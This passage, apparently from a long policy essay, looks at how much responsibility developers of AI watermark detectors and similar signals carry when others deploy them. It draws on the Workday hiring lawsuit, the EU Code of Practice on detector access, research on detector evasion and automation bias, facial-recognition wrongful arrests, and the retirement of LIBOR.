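Software vendors usually say the deployer is responsible. Workday, whose recruitment software is the subject of a discrimination case in California, described itself in November 2026 as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features. Workday argued that, because of this variety, applicants to hundreds of employers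 can't sue together. TechTarget's opinion article on the other hiring case, *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), argues that a ruling against Eightfold would stretch developers' responsibility, and that legislators should settle the matter instead of courts applying decades-old laws.

The vendors' point about control is reasonable, because an employer chooses whether a low score means rejection or a second look and can change that rule without telling anyone. If developers were held responsible for every such choice, they might stop selling to small organisations or demand intrusive monitoring of how customers work.

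The applicants suing Workday want the developer held responsible as well. Derek Mobley, who brought the case, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that one rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let his main claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. She reasoned that anti-discrimination law would be much weaker if employers could escape it by giving the work to software. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Neither ruling decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

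Treating the developer as an agent doesn't excuse the employer, so these rulings could lead to shared responsibility. The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers by giving them separate duties. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg tells companies that Anthropic's watermark fulfils Anthropic's duty to mark its output but not the companies' own duties to disclose AI content. A company that builds a vendor's model into its own branded product may itself become a provider.

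When several people share responsibility for an AI system, it can easily happen that none of them takes it. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many of the engineers didn't see the questions in ethical AI guidelines as theirs to answer, or didn't think they had the power to act on them. Engineers build AI systems from modules that others have made, so each can treat ethical questions as work for someone earlier or later in the chain. For example, an engineer who makes a general component can say that its effects depend on the product, even though the product team may disclaim them because it didn't build the component.

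Widder and Nafus favour "located accountability", an idea from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in which people start from their own position and take responsibility for their relationships with others. They criticise checklists that assume an engineer can see and control the whole system, but they don't conclude that one party should take responsibility for everything. For a developer, that would mean answering for the detector's error rates, its results page and what customers are told, and asking the customers it deals with directly what they do with a reading. Their interviews can't show how common the engineers' attitude is, but vendors make a similar argument when they say that only their customers decide.

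In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a more practical test, placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For oversight signals, who that is depends on the mistake. The developer can most cheaply discover that a detector fails on short texts or that a results page misleads people. Only the university can decide whether translation is allowed, and it can easily ask for a student's drafts. Preventing some mistakes requires information from both, for example to estimate the false positive rate on a particular university's coursework. In those cases, a rule requiring each party to tell the other what it knows would do more good than blaming one of them.

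The Workday case also shows why records of use matter after harm has occurred. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. To belong to the group, a person has to show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Rejected applicants can't see which features an employer had switched on.

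## What should a developer do when the map shows a use the signal cannot support?

A developer that finds an unsupported use can test the signal for that use, change what the signal reports, limit who receives it, set conditions on its use, or withhold it. The choice depends mostly on why the signal can't support the use. The map for the invented watermark detector included several reasons.

| Why the signal can't support the use | Example from the map | What might help |
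|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested it on this material | A platform labels posts that people polished with the model | Test it on such posts |
| People misread the result | A misconduct panel takes "watermark detected" to mean cheating | Reword the results page and require other evidence |
| The affected person never learns of the result | An employer's software rejects an applicant | Refuse access for that purpose |
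| The signal answers a different question | A prosecutor wants to know who wrote a threat | Exclude the use, since no test or wording will fix it |

### Testing the signal for the new use

If the only thing missing is evidence, the developer can collect it, but the test material has to resemble what the deployer will check. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) describes an example from Facebook's deepfake detection contest. The entry that ranked first on videos Facebook had made for the contest was about 83% accurate on them. On videos from real users, it was about 57% accurate, little better than guessing, and fell to 905th place. The best entry on the real users' videos was only about 65% accurate.

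The test also has to be large enough to show that false positives are rare. If a detector flags none of n human texts, its maker can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 texts with none flagged, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Unmarked human writing is easy to find in these quantities, but a misconduct panel needs evidence from essays with a recorded writing history, which are scarce. The watermark company could pay students to write under observation, but even a large test wouldn't help the detector tell permitted translations from forbidden essays.

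### Changing what the signal reports

A detector doesn't have to give a verdict on every text. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), the SynthID-Text detector that Google released has two thresholds and reports a text as watermarked, unwatermarked or uncertain.

Suppose the watermark company adds an "uncertain" result for p-values between 0.0001 and 0.01. Of the hypothetical university's 10,000 essays, 147 would move from flagged to uncertain, 60 with the watermark and 87 without it. Almost all the flags that arose by chance would therefore disappear. As with a stricter threshold, though, the detector would still flag most of the students who used permitted translation.

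To help them, the company has to change the wording on the results page. It could replace "AI-generated" with a statement that the model probably chose most of the words, and that a translation of someone's own draft gives the same result. In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) warns that these tools may give people false confidence in content marked as genuine, so the page should add to a negative result that an AI may still have written the text.

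For some uses, the company could stop reporting on single texts. The university office that wants to know how much coursework passes through the model could upload 500 essays and get one estimate, corrected for the error rates. If the service rejected batches padded with copies of the same essay, a lecturer couldn't use it to check one student.

### What the EU Code requires of a detector

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, probably contains the most detailed public rules on releasing a detector. Independent experts drafted it to help companies comply with the AI Act's duty to mark AI output and make it detectable. Signing is voluntary, but signatories have to carry out the measures the Code words as obligations. The Commission says 103 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed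 the section for AI providers by 18 November.

Commitment 2 requires a signatory to give people a way to check whether its AI generated or altered a piece of content. This can be a public specification, a downloadable program or an online service. If the general public may see the content, the public must normally be able to use the detector.

Access must be free. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large volumes if the service is expensive to run. But some groups never pay and face no limit on volume, including regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society organisations.

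The Code makes an exception for free-form text, such as a passage pasted into a message, which can't carry metadata. Watermarks in such text are less reliable, and detection results may mislead people. A company may therefore limit text detection to verified expert users with a legitimate need, as Anthropic does in its private preview. The company must lift the restriction once more reliable methods become standard.

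The expert users named in the Code are largely the groups that always get free access, including law enforcement and educational organisations. On the invented map, a prosecutor and a misconduct panel were two of the three most worrying users. So a company may turn away a curious member of the public, who can do little damage with a misleading result, but it must admit people who can charge a suspect or fail a student. These institutions do at least have other evidence and some form of appeal. The Code also calls for "appropriate access controls and safeguards", which a company could reasonably interpret as permission to ask applicants what they will use a result to decide, though Commitment 2 doesn't require it to ask.

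Users can download a result as a digitally signed file, which must contain at least a hash of the content, an identifier for the detector and the time. A hash is a short code calculated from the content, and changing even one comma produces a different code. A student could use the hash to check whether the lecturer had tested the essay exactly as submitted. With a signed result, The Intercept's reporters could have shown Google which file Gemini had checked and when. However, a signature proves only what the detector returned, and a signed file may look more conclusive than it is. The Code doesn't require the file to state the detector's version, threshold or error rates, but a developer can add these, along with a list of validated uses.

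A company must delete submitted content immediately after checking it, although it may keep minimal records such as traffic logs for a limited time to prevent abuse. Deletion protects a reporter's leaked document or a student's essay, but it also prevents the company from repeating a disputed check from its own files, so the institution and the accused person should each keep a copy. The Code does allow feedback from users who opt in, so a developer could ask them which decision a result was for.

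Results must be easy to understand and, where technically possible, must show whether they come from metadata, a watermark or another technique. Companies may also report how much of the content their AI produced, but the Code encourages them to offer such details in tiers to avoid confusing the public. Testing whether people understand the results is optional.

The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years. An access form already has to establish who the applicant is, so asking what decision they intend to use the signal for would be a small addition.

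### Can outsiders check the detector?

Limiting a detector to experts makes sense only if they can find out how far to trust it. Nemecek and colleagues argue that they currently can't. Google and Anthropic have given assurances about their watermarks, but most of the evidence concerns the published method, and outsiders don't know the settings the companies use.

Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two small open models, with the detection threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts. The detector caught 39% of marked prose at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens. The Code requires watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, so in this test the detector missed most marked texts at the length where this requirement starts. On computer code, it did barely better than chance. The companies' own detectors may do far better, but nobody outside the companies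 can confirm it.

Nemecek and colleagues want companies to release matched samples of marked and unmarked output, provide scores as well as verdicts, and disclose their settings. Users currently cannot tell, for example, whether a company switches the watermark off where the next word is highly predictable. They also propose three remedies that need several parties to cooperate: accredited auditors, a shared test protocol, and a common way to query every company's detector. At present, someone whose writing a detector wrongly attributes to a model can dispute the result only through the company that produced it.

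The Code meets some of these demands. Signatories must test their detectors under realistic conditions and measure errors on content of different lengths and kinds. Regulators can request the compliance documents and access to the detector. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together, for instance through a shared service. But the Code doesn't expressly require them to publish their error rates, and bringing in independent testers is optional. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) suggests that government action may help bring about independent assessment.

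Researchers with access could already answer some of the open questions. They could run a detector on thousands of old human essays, or on essays they had polished with the model, and count how many it flags. They couldn't compare a model's marked output with what it would have written without the mark, because only the company can turn the mark off. The company could help most by publishing an error rate for each row of its map and noting which rows lack one.

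### The detection dilemma

Developers also have a good reason to hold some information back, because the more accessible a detector becomes, the more easily people can get around it. Leibowicz and colleagues call this the detection dilemma. After consulting ten specialists from media, civil society and industry, they described five levels of exposure.

| What the developer does | What follows |
|---|---|
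| Publishes the trained detector | Anyone can run and study it, and the developer can't take it back |
| Lets anyone submit unlimited content | People can learn from the answers what passes |
| Publishes the design without the trained detector | Only groups with data and expertise can rebuild it |
| Gives approved users limited access | The developer can monitor accounts and close them |
| Keeps the detector private | It lasts longest but helps nobody else |

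If a platform labels a fake immediately, whoever made it learns that the detector caught it. A total for the whole platform reveals nothing about any one file, so measuring a whole collection does less harm to individuals and keeps the detector useful for longer.

Leibowicz and colleagues conclude that no level of exposure is best for every purpose. They suggest giving the strongest detectors to a few trusted organisations and weaker ones to a wider group through hubs, such as non-profits that support fact-checkers. A hub would vet and train its users, and could lose access if it vetted them badly. Hubs might become gatekeepers that favour well-connected newsrooms, and would need funding. But a hub that knows its users could find out how they use a reading more easily than a developer with thousands of applicants.

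*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to measure how much an attacker gains from a public text detector. It found that a yes-or-no verdict reveals much less than a score. Rewording a text often removes a watermark even without access to a detector, and a public verdict made removal only slightly easier. Forgery remained very rare when attackers saw only the verdict, but became a serious threat when they saw detailed scores.

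The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, also tested a compromise. The model marks its text with two secret keys, and the company releases a detector for only one of them. Anyone who uses the public detector to tamper with a text changes one half of the mark more than the other, and the company can spot the difference. This check caught most of the forgeries in their tests. The researchers describe the risk of a public detector as real but bounded.

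These results complicate Nemecek and colleagues' request for scores. A developer could give the public a verdict and reserve scores for auditors, courts and accredited researchers. Opening a detector to the public also has effects that a study of attackers doesn't measure. A student could check an essay before handing it in, and any employer could screen cover letters.

Cryptography can restrict access more precisely. In *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026) designed detection keys that work only on certain content, such as text on one topic. A company's compliance team could then check the company's published reports but not employees' private drafts. The system is a prototype and depends on software that sorts texts into topics consistently. A key also doesn't limit how its results are used, so a university with a key for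 its own coursework could use it for an anonymous survey or a misconduct charge. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't stop an authorised user from misusing a key on content it covers.

### Do warnings work?

Developers often rely on a warning, which costs little and doesn't turn any customers away. The best evidence on how well warnings work comes from facial recognition. Police software compares a picture of a suspect with a collection of photographs and returns people who look similar. ACLU lawyers note that police departments and the companies selling the software routinely warn officers that a match does not identify anyone. Michigan State Police, for example, print a notice in capitals on their reports that the match is "an investigative lead only" (Garvie, 2023).

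Detroit police had a match from the state police when they investigated Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. They put his photograph in a lineup of six and showed the lineup to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. She picked Williams, and officers arrested him in January 2020. He spent about 30 hours in custody for a crime he hadn't committed.

A lineup only partly provides the further evidence the warning calls for, because it can repeat the software's mistake. The software selects people who resemble the suspect, so a witness is likely to choose the same person for the same reason. In an invented example, half of all matches are correct, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 70% of the time. If a witness would pick an innocent suspect only 10% of the time, a positive identification raises the chance that the match is correct to 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.05), or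 88%. But if the software chose the innocent suspect for a close resemblance, the witness might pick them 60% of the time. The chance is then 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.30), or 54%, barely higher than before the lineup. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups that followed a match in this way.

In January 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that, of 23 police departments with detailed enough records to examine, 15 had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Christopher Gatlin spent 16 months in jail and needed more than two years to clear his name after a match in St. Louis. Techdirt's *Cops Are Still Bypassing Facial Recognition Controls To Build Cases* reports that investigators there ignored the software company's guidance and their own department's rules. The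 lead detective later admitted in court that he had improperly steered the witness.

The ACLU concludes that the warnings don't work. The records don't fully prove that, because nobody has counted the wrongful arrests warnings prevented. They do show that officers can disregard a prominent and correct warning even when someone's freedom is at stake. Some departments also make it hard to discover that they used the software. Police in Coral Springs, Florida, added a message to search results asking officers not to document the lead, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The department said it would disclose the source if asked in a criminal case, but a defendant may not know to ask.

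Detroit replaced its warning with specific rules when it settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Police may not arrest someone on a facial recognition match alone, or on a match followed directly by a lineup. They need independent evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they show the suspect's photograph to a witness. The department also agreed to review its cases back to 2017.

A warning that a detector's result should not be the "sole basis" for a decision has the same weakness as the notice on the Michigan reports. A lecturer can satisfy it by rereading a flagged essay and deciding that it sounds robotic. A better condition would require specific further evidence, such as an edit history or a false citation, before a university charges a student with misconduct. The developer then has to enforce the condition, because deployers may ignore it. Many projects in the search of public code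 apparently ignored their models' terms. A developer that runs its detector as an online service can close the account of a university that breaks the terms, but it loses that control if it publishes the trained detector.

### When human review catches a mistake

Many policies also require a person to review the result. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested a similar arrangement in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored a simulated flight using gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that they knew was imperfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

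Training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%.

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

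People sometimes catch errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a period when a technical fault gave some families in Allegheny County the wrong child-welfare risk scores. Hotline workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had grounds to disagree because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, whereas a lecturer with only an essay and a score has much less information to check the score against.

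The order in which reviewers see the evidence also matters. Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including one that had them make their own decision first. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often but liked these designs least.

A university could apply this by having a panel member read the drafts and write down an opinion before seeing the detector's reading. However, if only flagged essays reach the panel, its members already know the detector flagged the essay. The university could mix in some unflagged essays with the names removed, so that receiving a file doesn't count against the student. This would take more staff time, and institutions often buy a detector to save staff time.

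A developer can make an appeal process a condition of access and ask deployers to report each year how many flags they overturned and why. The reports don't need to include names. If most successful appeals involve translation, the developer knows which part of its results page to change first.

### Withholding or withdrawing a detector

Some signals do more harm than good even with conditions attached, and the developer may decide not to release them. OpenAI built a text watermark but explained in 2024 why it hadn't released it. Nemecek and colleagues report that its concerns included large numbers of wrongly flagged texts and an unfair burden on non-native English speakers, who rely more on AI writing help. Fábrega and colleagues also cite a reported commercial concern that people might use ChatGPT less. Without the watermark, universities continued to check for AI text using classifiers,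 whose makers have less control over false positives.

A company that generates AI content in the EU no longer has this choice, because the AI Act requires it to make its output detectable. The transition period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026. The Code doesn't require companies to provide forensic detectors, which look for signs of AI in content without a mark, because its drafters thought these tools were not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. Companies that do provide one may limit access to verified experts.

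OpenAI's 2023 classifier was a tool of this kind, and it had some of the safeguards developers now recommend. It didn't accept texts under 1,000 characters, and it sorted the rest into five groups from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated, with "unclear" in the middle. These safeguards didn't make up for its low accuracy, and OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July 2023, less than six months after launch.

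Withdrawing the classifier was the right decision, but OpenAI did little to help people who had relied on it. It added a short note to the original announcement, giving low accuracy as the reason and saying it was researching better methods. The note didn't offer a replacement or explain what schools should do about accusations already under way. At least the classifier had been available for only six months, so institutions had little time to write it into their rules. Perspective API will have run for almost ten years when it closes at the end of 2026, so many more systems depend on it.

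### What the end of LIBOR showed

Financial regulators have far more experience of retiring a number that other people's rules depend on. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a set of interest rates based on what large banks said it would cost them to borrow from one another. Lenders used it to set the interest on mortgages, company loans and many other contracts, for example at "LIBOR plus 2%". A British government review in 2012 estimated that at least $300 trillion of contracts referred to it. By then, traders had been caught pressing colleagues to submit false figures, and banks were lending to each other so rarely that even honest figures were often based on guesswork.

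Ending it took more than seven years from the first public warning.

| What LIBOR's users needed | What regulators and the industry did | What a detector's developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | In July 2017, Britain's regulator warned that LIBOR might not survive beyond 2021 | Announce a last day and contact every known deployer |
| A replacement | In the US, a rate called SOFR, based on actual overnight loans | Run the old and new detectors side by side and publish how often they disagree |
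| A fallback rule | More than 15,000 firms adopted standard terms for switching rates | Supply a model rule for cases that are open when the detector closes |
| Time for old contracts | Some rates continued in an artificial form until September 2024 | Keep the old detector running for appeals |

Notice alone didn't stop people from signing new contracts that used LIBOR. The value of contracts using the dollar version rose from about $200 trillion at the end of 2016 to about $223 trillion at the end of 2020. American regulators eventually told banks to stop writing new ones. A developer should likewise stop admitting new deployers when it announces a closure.

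Many contracts had a fallback rule, but it was meant for LIBOR being missing for a day or two. Some of these rules would have applied the last published rate until the contract ended, turning a variable interest rate into a fixed one. Congress passed a law in 2022 to replace LIBOR in contracts without a workable fallback. A university could make the same mistake by letting an old reading stand when the detector is no longer available and the student can't repeat the test. It would be safer to drop the reading and decide the case on the remaining evidence.

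Replacing LIBOR also required adjusting the new rate. SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR was, so the standard terms added a fixed amount based on the typical difference over five years. A developer could similarly set a new detector's threshold so that it flags the same share of essays as the old one, but the two might flag different students. Two lenders can accept an adjustment that is fair on average, but that doesn't help a student whom only the new detector flags.

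In its *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013), IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, recommended that any organisation running a benchmark have a written plan for ending it. The plan should be proportionate to the number of contracts that depend on the benchmark and the harm that ending it could cause, so the organisation needs at least a rough idea of who uses it. The organisation should also encourage users to include sound fallback rules in their contracts, and give notice and reasons before making a major change. IOSCO also called for audits and a complaints process independent of the people who calculated the disputed figure. Nemecek and colleagues want similar checks on watermark detectors. LIBOR's users were still badly prepared when the 2017 warning came, four years after the principles were published, so a developer can't assume that deployers will write fallback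 rules just because it advises them to.

The EU Code covers part of this. A signatory may retire a detector if it provides a replacement that is at least as capable and can still read the old marks. If it stops offering the detector without a replacement, for example because it goes out of business, it must give the detector to regulators so they can check older content. This is more than users of OpenAI's classifier got. However, the rule on retirement sets no notice period and doesn't require a fallback for open cases. It also leaves an accused student dependent on a regulator's willingness to run the old detector.

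LIBOR's replacement applied to future payments, but a developer that withdraws a detector because of errors has to consider past decisions too. Under the Code's deletion rule, it won't have the essays or articles people submitted, so it can't find the wrong results itself. But it can tell the deployers on its map which versions and dates are affected, so they can search their signed results for those dates and reopen the cases.
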